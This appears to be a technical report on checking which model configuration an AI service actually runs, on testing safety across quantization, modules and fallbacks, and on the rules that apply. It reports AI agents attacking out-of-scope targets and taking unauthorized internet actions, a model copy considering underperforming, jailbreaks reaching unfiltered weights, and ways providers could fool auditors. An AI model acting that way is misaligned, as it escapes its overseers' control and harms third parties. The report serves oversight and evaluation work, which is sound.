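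Whether the method works on the smallest models depends on the prompt. A request for one number from 1 to 100 has low entropy (few possible answers), and only 6% of the 4-bit model's answers to it were tells. Those tells came from differences in length or format, and none remained when the researchers removed these features. Detection improved with model size. On the 16-bit prompt without those features, 35% of answers were tells at 0.6 billion parameters, 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion, where every prompt worked. The researchers didn't repeat this controlled comparison on larger models.

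Results from commercial services are harder to interpret. Using eight answers from each offering, IRIS perfectly separated a 16-bit offering of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from an FP8 one (AUC 1.00), but its AUC was only 0.67 for a 4-bit and an 8-bit offering of DeepSeek V3.2. Each offering came from a different provider, so precision may not explain these results. IRIS also perfectly separated two providers that both advertised FP8 for the same Mistral model.

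### Allowing for honest differences

A provider may use a different temperature, add a standard system prompt or penalize repeated words without serving the wrong model. *API-TAIL* describes a test that is meant to ignore such choices and flag only answers from another model. The verifier runs the claimed model locally and gives each of the service's answers a score:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

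Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. An answer with z = 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's typical answers.

A higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising, while partial substitution adds a few that stand out from the rest. The verifier therefore tries 151 temperatures between 0.3 and 1.8 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift shared by all the answers. The verifier then counts the answers with z above 3.

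The threshold for this count comes from local runs of the claimed model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might use. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the verifier tolerates seven unusual answers in 200. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from another model, and the verifier detects the substitution only if at least eight answers are unusual.

On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. Its power was 1.00 when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced Qwen. When the previous Qwen release was the substitute, power was 0.33 on short answers from one provider and at most 0.07 on long answers from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

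*API-TAIL* reports that the rank test and MMD had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests once they had to tolerate the same settings. This comparison used adapted versions of the two tests, answers of at most 30 tokens, and one main substitute for each of the two claimed models. It also changes the tests' purpose, because Zhu and colleagues wanted to catch rounded weights, while *API-TAIL* accepts FP8 and 4-bit weights as legitimate. On short answers, its test flagged services that used 4-bit floating-point weights in at most 1.3% of trials, so a customer who paid for 16-bit precision would need a different test.

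The verdict depends heavily on the list of accepted settings. When the researchers left out the penalties for repeated words, Qwen's own developer failed the test in 27% of trials. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. The service may have been running the right model, but the prompt changed its configuration.

### Auditing resellers

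A relay passes requests from customers to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheap test for relays. The verifier asks five simple questions, 50 times each. Each question has a limited set of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours. The verifier then compares how often each answer appears with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service, usually the developer's own.

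For each question, Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts differ from what a single shared distribution would give:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a model has to choose between blue and red. The developer's service chooses blue 700 times out of 1,000, and the relay chooses it 25 times out of 50. The combined share of blue is 69%, so the expected number of blue choices for the relay is 34.5. Adding up the terms for both colours and both services gives χ² = 8.9, with a p-value of about 0.003.

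The verifier combines the five p-values in a way that gives small ones most of the weight:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

If the other four questions show no difference, with p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.014, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. The combined test can therefore detect a substitution that shows up in the answers to only one question.

Miao and colleagues tested 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, drawn from 16 models and including close relatives such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For the four claimed models they studied more closely, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored answers cost at most $0.96 per model.

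A verifier can use the same counts to estimate how often a relay uses a declared fallback model. If a fraction π of requests goes to the fallback, the expected share of each answer is (1 − π) times its share from the main model plus π times its share from the fallback. The verifier picks the π that best fits the counts. In simulations, this estimate became more accurate with more requests.

A relay can fail the test without changing the model, because even small changes to the settings caused some models to fail. The test also would not show whether a relay cuts reasoning short on requests that ask for more, because the researchers turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it as low as possible.

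### What counts as the reference

All of these comparisons need a trusted reference. This can be a local copy if the model is open, but is usually the developer's own service if it is closed. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's API, or the API's current answers with its earlier ones, but neither comparison shows whether Anthropic is serving the configuration it tested.

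An evaluator with access before release could save answers from the tested configuration so that customers could later compare them with the live service's answers. Miao and colleagues store 5,000 answers for each model, which would take up little space. The evaluator would also have to record the settings, because a difference in any of them could cause a mismatch.

When IRIS flags a mismatch, the verdict alone doesn't show what changed. In audits of 80 requests, it flagged a different base model 78% of the time, a change between the lowest and highest reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small temperature change 8% of the time.

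Detecting a substitute model takes more requests when it answers a smaller share of them. For a typical pair of commercial models, IRIS needed about 8 requests to detect 40% substitution and 64 to detect 5%, so the number doubled each time the share halved. It quadruples if the claimed model's answers often look like the substitute's.

Most of the calculations also assume that the service routes each request independently, an assumption that the "sticky" routing in Anthropic's 2025 fault violated. In a simulation with 30% substitution and 80 requests, the power of IRIS fell from 1.00 to 0.77 when the service switched models in runs of about 16 requests. Spreading requests over several accounts and days reduces this problem. None of these tests can rule out a provider that recognizes test queries and answers them with the genuine model.

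### Switches that few requests trigger

If a switch weakens a model's answers to 0.03% of requests, as Fable 5's original safeguard did, a verifier needs to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one weakened answer. The verifier still has to recognize that answer as weakened.

If a weakened answer stood out as often as the 4-bit answers did in IRIS, 42% of the time, the verifier would need about 24,000 requests to see one stand out. That single answer would be useful evidence of weakening only if no more than about two in a million honest answers stood out. If 5% of honest answers stood out, as IRIS allows, the verifier would need about 42 million requests.

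Targeted prompts help far more than a larger random sample. A request for random digits would never trigger a safeguard that responds to questions about training language models. If that safeguard triggers on 30% of prompts about pretraining, nine such prompts give a 96% chance of triggering it at least once.

To show that the answers got worse, the verifier has to compare success rates. If the safeguard triggers on every task in a set and lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, running about 80 tasks on the service and 80 on a reference gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it triggers on only 30% of the tasks, the overall rate falls to 74%, and the verifier needs about 770 tasks on each for the same chance of detection.

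### Testing for a disabled module

In the 32-configuration example, the provider promised to keep the cybersecurity module off. A customer can ask questions that the model should be able to answer only with the module on. A correct expert answer shows that the provider broke the promise, as long as the model couldn't have guessed it, found it with a search tool or learned it outside the module.

That last condition matters for GRAM because its training also puts some restricted knowledge into the core. Someone with the weights should therefore first pick out questions that a copy with the module off gets wrong. Guessing is easier to rule out, because a model that guesses on 20 questions with four options each gets 10 or more right in only about 1.4% of tests.

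A wrong answer doesn't prove that the module is off. The question may be too hard even with the module on, or the model may refuse a question it could answer. A filter, a steering vector or a fallback to another model can also hide the knowledge. Suppose a copy with the module on answers 70% of the questions correctly. If the service gets 20 in a row wrong, it almost certainly isn't behaving like that copy. But a filter in front of a model with the module on would produce the same result, and anyone who got past the filter could still reach the knowledge.

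Where the service returns probabilities, its loss on specialist text should be more informative. This is an inference from the GRAM results, which Roland and colleagues obtained with full access to their own models. The customer supplies a text of N tokens, preferably one published after the model's training, and computes

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the service gives to the token that actually comes next. The model only has to predict the text, so it has no question to refuse. If the service reports just the 20 likeliest next tokens, the customer can send the start of a passage, request one token, and see whether the true continuation is on the list and how probable it is.

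The gap in loss may be small, but it is measurable. If the loss is 2.50 with the module on and 5% higher with it off, the gap is about 0.13. If the per-token gap between the two copies has a standard deviation of about 1, the average over 1,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap is easy to detect.

Customers without the weights could compare two accounts with different declared profiles. Cybersecurity text should have a higher loss on the account with the module off, while general text should have about the same loss on both. A loss on cybersecurity text between the levels expected with the module on and off could mean that the module is running at partial strength.

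Post-training, which the GRAM models had not gone through, changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. A steering vector or a hidden prompt could also raise the loss on specialist text while the module stays on. A high loss is better evidence than a refusal, but it doesn't prove that the module is off.

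## How far test results carry over between configurations

A verifier may find out exactly which configuration a service is running and discover that nobody has tested it. The provider can reply that this doesn't matter, because the configuration is a reduced version of one that passed its tests. The argument has three steps:

1. The reduced configuration can do no more than the full one.
2. The full configuration passed its safety tests.
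3. The reduced configuration is therefore safe and needs no tests of its own.

If this were right, the provider in the 32-configuration example would only need to test the model at 16 bits with all four modules on.

Whether a reduced version would also pass a safety test depends on why the full configuration passed. If the full model can't plan a cyberattack even when it tries, a weaker version probably can't either. But the full model may have passed because it refused the dangerous requests, or because a filter stopped them. A reduced version could then keep most of the ability and refuse less often.

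Suppose the full model complies with 2% of harmful requests and gives useful help in 60% of those cases, so 1.2% of harmful requests succeed. A reduced version complies with 20% of harmful requests and gives useful help in only 50% of those cases, so 10% succeed, about eight times the full model's rate.

### Finding the strongest configuration

Even the claim that a reduced configuration can do no more than the full one needs checking. It usually holds for rounded weights and ablated modules, but reasoning effort is less predictable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model at six effort levels on puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize ran the games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the task to the model and controls what information the model keeps between steps. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the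 model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and the scores have no error bars. The run with no reasoning also cost more than the run at maximum effort, at $49,791 compared with $26,098.

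The harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. An evaluator who had used only the Standard harness might have taken 62.7% as the model's limit, yet a customer using the Provider Adapter could have exceeded it with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had shown a similar effect in July, which OpenAI described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

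API customers often write their own harnesses, so a provider can't test every harness people will use. The evaluator has to search for the strongest configuration, which may not be the one with every setting at its maximum.

None of these scores show how effort affects refusals. More reasoning could help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, but it could also improve the answer if the model complies.

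### What rounding does to answers and refusals

Rounding often has little effect on benchmark scores, as the earlier comparisons showed, but many answers can change while the score stays about the same. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and rounding makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the score is still 80%.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found the same pattern in safety tests of three open chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. Another language model judged whether the finished reply was harmful. When 8-bit copies replaced the 16-bit originals, the verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests across the three models. The changes went in both directions, so the rate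 of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

At 4 bits, two of the models changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own labels suggest a larger rise of 19.4 points, but with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). Llama-3.2-3B didn't change on this test. Kaya also gave it 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around safety training, and let it write its own opening. It complied with 34.8% of these at 4 bits, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. But it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing danger.

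To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random versions moved the results by several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors also reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors a rounding method makes, and the number of bits predicts it poorly. Two programs produced versions of Qwen2.5-3B with the same number of bits per weight, but the model's refusals changed in only one version.

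Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Quality was scored by how closely answers matched reference texts. In ten combinations, this score rose or stayed close to the original while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Five of the ten appear here. AWQ and GPTQ are rounding methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

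| Model | Rounding | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | 4-bit GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because a jump of 8.5 points suggests that the small model's answers changed a lot, which a careful engineer would investigate. The Llama 3B and Mistral rows are more worrying because the quality score barely changed, so an engineer would have little reason to investigate.

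Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits, and the model refused less in one study and more in the other. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and their rounding methods also differed. A provider that ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Results were more consistent for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. It changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models and had no clear effect in the two that Kaya tested, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after further checks.

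These models are small, and the effects may be smaller in frontier models. The experiments still show that a good benchmark score can't replace a refusal test. A developer can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at one precision and badly at another.

### Safeguards and fallback models

Refusal training is stored in the weights, so rounding the weights changes it directly. Filters are separate programs, but a reduced configuration can weaken them too. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has less to read at low effort. A classifier that reads the model's activations may become less accurate on a rounded model if its developers fitted it to the 16-bit version. GRAM raises a similar problem because a developer might train the model to refuse with all modules on and then serve it with some of them off, which the GRAM experiments didn't test.

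Some safeguards exist only in one product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It says that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, largely fixed the problem. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get these changes.

A fallback model has its own weights and test record. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Someone who wants to know how "Fable 5.2" behaves therefore has to look at all three models.

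The handover also needs testing, because a fallback model sometimes continues an answer that another model began. In Kaya's experiment, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with harmful requests when it wrote the whole answer, but gave harmful replies to 18% of them when the first eight tokens came from a copy of the model with its refusals removed. That is close to a worst case, but tests in which Opus 4.8 answers from the beginning don't cover handovers.

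### What Anthropic tested

For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "depending on context". It used Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and Fable 5 to assess the version the public gets.

For some tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used a third version, an earlier "helpful-only" copy of the model without the usual safeguards against harmful answers, since a model that refuses can look less capable than it is. Anthropic didn't directly compare this copy with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar". That is plausible, but even the estimate of maximum capability therefore relies partly on an untested assumption. The copy also showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small share of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly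 affect its conclusions.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because the classifiers detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. This result describes ordinary use, but an attacker who gets a request past the classifiers reaches the same weights as Mythos 5, which scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Anthropic considers its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. A regulator who saw only Fable 5's score would learn little about what happens if those safeguards fail.

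Anthropic also uses a limited version of the argument that a model with reduced capabilities is safe. One of its risk thresholds concerns models that could automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as AI. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, its conclusion about this threshold relied on a limit it had established for a more capable earlier model. Anthropic had to assess Mythos 5 directly because it was more capable than any earlier model. Relying on an earlier model's limit is sound for capability, as long as that model was better at the relevant tasks and not just on average.

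Outside testers may also get a different version of a model than the public does. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, discusses a case in which the testing organization METR received an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". If the early version lacked a dangerous capability, the released model probably lacks it too. But the model's honesty and tendency to refuse requests could have changed in either direction before release.

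Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers probably see fewer such failures, but the test doesn't show how many those safeguards would have stopped.

### Astra with its classifiers off

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model was supposed to attack only certain targets. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an attack on software outside that scope, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The 29.2% figure is better treated as evidence of what could happen if the classifiers failed than as an estimate for the public service, because OpenAI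 designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. UK AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

OpenAI had reported much better results from its own test at launch. Astra went beyond its authorized scope in 0% of cases, while Sol did so in 48% without production safeguards. Six days after launch, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. UK AISI's results, published on September 28, support that warning.

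A later test measured capability more directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had again disabled the safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. Stricter safeguards affect what ordinary users can get the model to do, but they don't make the underlying model less capable.

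A test may underestimate what a model can do even with the safeguards turned off. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI warned that the results show minimum capabilities. A success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the harness was poor or the budget too small. Sol's failures are therefore weaker evidence about Sol than Astra's successes are about Astra.

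Tests without safeguards can also be dangerous. In 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs of another cybersecurity evaluation, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. This is a good reason to run such tests on as few configurations as possible.

### Testing many combinations

In the 32-configuration example, the full capability tests should start with all four modules on at 16 bits, a strong harness and the safeguards off. Testing each module separately isn't enough, because some tasks need knowledge from two subjects. Suppose a task has two steps that each need a different module, and the model succeeds at each step 20% of the time without the right module and 80% with it. It completes the whole task 4% of the time with neither module, 16% with one and 64% with both, whereas adding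 the two 12-point gains to the 4% would give an estimate of 28%.

The evaluator should also check that the all-on configuration is the strongest, for example by comparing its loss on virology text with the loss when only the virology module is on. Modules could interfere with one another, as the adapters did in the GRAM experiments.

Refusal tests are cheap enough to run on all 32 configurations. The evaluator gives each configuration the same prompts as a reference and counts the verdicts that change. If a share d of the verdicts changes and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size s, the number of prompts is roughly

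n = 7.8 · d / s²

In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B, 67 of the 400 verdicts (about 17%) changed. At that rate, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points takes about 530 prompts per configuration. At 500 tokens per answer, testing all 32 configurations takes about 8.5 million tokens, which costs a few dozen dollars at a few dollars per million tokens. Detecting a shift of one point takes about 13,000 prompts per configuration. With 32 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one or two will look significant by chance, so the evaluator should retest any significant results with new prompts.

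Longer tests are much more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's simulated network cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs on each of 32 configurations would cost about $65,000 and take nearly 6,000 hours of running time, and trials with human experts would cost even more. The evaluator could instead test the strongest configuration and those with the most traffic, and sample the rest. But if one of the 32 configurations has a serious fault, a random sample of eight has only a 25% chance of including it.

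Sampling works better if the modules are independent, meaning that switching one on has the same effect whatever the others are doing. For two modules A and B, the evaluator can measure the interaction

I = y(A and B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

where y is a test result such as the refusal rate. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests with neither module on, 93% with virology on and 92% with cybersecurity on, independence predicts 90% with both. If the measured rate is 80%, the interaction is −10 points, and the tests of single modules were misleading.

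Some evidence suggests that refusals interact in this way. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying blocks of weights from models with safety training into versions without it. Adding another safety-trained block sometimes made the model refuse less. Those blocks came from ordinary networks not trained to be separable, so GRAM's modules may behave better.

The evidence from GRAM concerns knowledge, not refusals. With fully labelled data, its training never switches on two modules at once, but the model still performed well with several on. Roland and colleagues' small story model kept topics separate when trained with up to 20 modules, although performance on removed topics rose modestly as the number of modules grew. To justify treating modules as independent in a commercial model, a provider would need to repeat such tests after refusal training, measure interactions between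 pairs of modules, and correctly predict the results for combinations it hadn't yet tested.

Four modules and a choice of two precisions make five switches, or 32 configurations. A standard design tests the 16 configurations that differ from a chosen starting point in an even number of switches. These 16 results are enough to estimate the effect of each switch and each pair of switches, if combinations of three or more have no additional effect. The evaluator can check this assumption by predicting the results for some of the other 16 configurations and then testing them.

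Twenty modules allow over a million combinations, even at one precision. A provider that needs only a dozen of these combinations can test them and program the server to reject the rest.

A capability limit measured in the strongest configuration also applies to the reduced ones, if the evaluator made a serious effort to find that limit. For example, if the model can't carry out a cyberattack with every module on, the provider can apply that result to a customer whose cybersecurity module is off. To make claims about behaviour, the provider has to test every configuration it serves, including its fallback models. Even if the model refuses 99% of harmful requests with every module on, the provider still has to measure the refusal rate with the cybersecurity module off.

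## What laws and safety policies say about changed configurations

A provider that tests one configuration and then serves another may have to test again or publish a report, or may have no further obligation, depending on which rules apply. Some rules regulate a model, others a version of a model or a whole system, and they differ on which changes require a new assessment. None of the main American and European AI laws requires a provider to show which configuration produced a particular answer.

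### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the model in the 32-configuration example exceeded that threshold, all 32 configurations would count as frontier models, because switching off a module or rounding the weights would not reduce the computing already used in training.

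The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The report does not have to state the model's precision, active modules or reasoning effort.

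The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough for a new report. One developer could count only changes to the weights, so turning on the cybersecurity module for a new group of customers would not require a report. Another could count any change that affects the results of its risk assessment. The wording seems to allow both, although a court might read it more strictly.

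The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the law. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon can count, so the virology and nuclear physics modules are relevant. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a cybersecurity module that merely helps a human hacker might fall outside this part of the law.

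SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban could cover a false promise to keep the cybersecurity module off if the provider presented the promise as a safeguard against catastrophic risk. It usually wouldn't cover a false promise of 16-bit precision, because precision mainly affects quality. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so a provider whose software left the module on by accident would have a stronger defense if it had been checking its servers.

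The law's incident rules fit switchable modules poorly. Developers must report unauthorized access or changes to a model's weights, but only if the access or change leads to death or injury. The law defines a weight as a number that training adjusts. A module's switch is a setting that the operator chooses, so an intruder who turned on the cybersecurity module would not have modified a weight.

California plans to review its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The review must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered by the law, but it need not consider whether they can verify which version is running.

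New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger for a report, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. The act also lets an office in the state's financial regulator make rules, so that office might be able to clarify which configuration changes count as substantial. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that enforcement starts in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

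*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that companies that only host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act. If the customer who was promised 16 bits bought access from a hosting company that secretly rounded an open model's weights to 8 bits, the Act's duties for frontier developers would not apply to that company. California's definition also depends on who trained the model.

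### The Illinois audit

Illinois follows the same approach but adds an outside audit, which California and New York do not require. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits for large developers start a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill described here as the Senate passed it, an auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer it audits, and its fee can't depend on the findings. The developer has to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports,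 lists material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

This version of the bill doesn't require the auditor to inspect a live server or compare the served configuration with the tested one. The audit's scope depends largely on the developer's own framework, which the bill requires the developer to follow. If the developer commits in its framework to new tests whenever the precision changes, the auditor can ask for deployment records and look for precision changes made without new tests. If the framework doesn't mention configurations, the developer could probably pass the audit while serving an untested configuration.

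The bill also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make the summaries for two versions of a model easier to compare, but it would not show which version a server is running.

An audit that checked the running configuration would probably cost more than one that did not. Panin cites an estimate by Brundage and colleagues that an audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000. They estimate that an audit at the second level, the first to check that the audited model is the deployed one, costs more than $1 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so the penalty alone gives a developer little reason to pay for the more thorough audit.

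### European rules for models and systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and the systems built with them. A model's provider has to keep its technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider also has to evaluate it and test how it responds to attacks. The Act doesn't mention changes in precision or active modules as reasons to repeat this work.

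The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat later development by the same provider as development of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Rounding the weights to 8 bits or training an adapter that removes the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, although the adapter could make the model much more dangerous.

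The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can choose to sign, comes closer to regulating configurations. Signatories write a report for each model that describes the versions they offer and how the safeguards and risks differ between them. They must update the report if they have reason to think their earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples of such reasons include further post-training, new tools and more computing at inference, when the model answers requests.

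All of these examples can make a model more capable. Rounding can reduce refusals while leaving most of the model's abilities intact, and the Code's general test could cover that too. But the provider would have no reason to update the report until it noticed the change. In the 32-configuration example, a signatory should describe the version with the cybersecurity module on if it offers that version to anyone. The customer would still not know which version answered a particular request.

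The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and substantial modifications, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A log could therefore comply without recording the model's precision or active modules. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

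A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the customer uses the model to sort job applications, an unplanned move to 8 bits would qualify if it made the system fail the Act's accuracy requirements. The move would not trigger these rules for a customer who uses the same model to write advertisements.

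### When companies promise to test again

Companies' safety policies are more specific about testing, but they also focus on increases in capability. The 2025 versions take three approaches, but companies often revise these policies, so the current wording may differ.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Turning on a module already in the weights would not increase effective compute. The policy did require tests of dangerous capabilities on versions without safety training.

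OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focused more on deployment, requiring a new review if a significant change in how OpenAI deployed a model meant that the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. Turning on the cybersecurity module for the public could meet that test, while an accidental change on a few servers would be a breach of OpenAI's controls, not a planned deployment. The framework called for capability tests to use the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

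Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for regular evaluations of the company's most powerful models and of any model with an exceptional jump in capability. It emphasized giving the model tools and supporting software during tests, so that the results would reflect what users could build with it. Under this approach, a reduced configuration would not normally trigger another test.

None of these policies requires a company to prove to the customer that the cybersecurity module is off.

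### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what results are acceptable, and it assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

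A similar plan for the 32-configuration example might allow the provider to switch from 16 to 8 bits if refusals of harmful requests fall by no more than two percentage points in a specified test. It might also allow any combination of the virology, nuclear physics and Lisp modules that the provider has tested, but prohibit the cybersecurity module for ordinary customers. The customer who was promised 16 bits would still need that separate promise, because an 8-bit version could satisfy the plan.

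This approach requires the provider and regulator to agree on the limits before anyone knows the results. It suits a planned change in precision better than a new jailbreak or an unfamiliar combination of modules. It also depends on accurate records, since a plan can't prevent a server from loading the wrong settings.

| Rule | What it regulates | What requires a new report or assessment | Evidence of the running configuration |
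|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Frontier models and modified versions | A "substantial" modification | None required |
| Illinois | Frontier models and modified versions | A "substantial" modification | No specific check; annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | A model throughout its life | A change that undermines the earlier case for accepting the risks | A description of the versions, not of each answer |
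| EU high-risk rules | An AI system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Event logs, with no required field for precision or modules |
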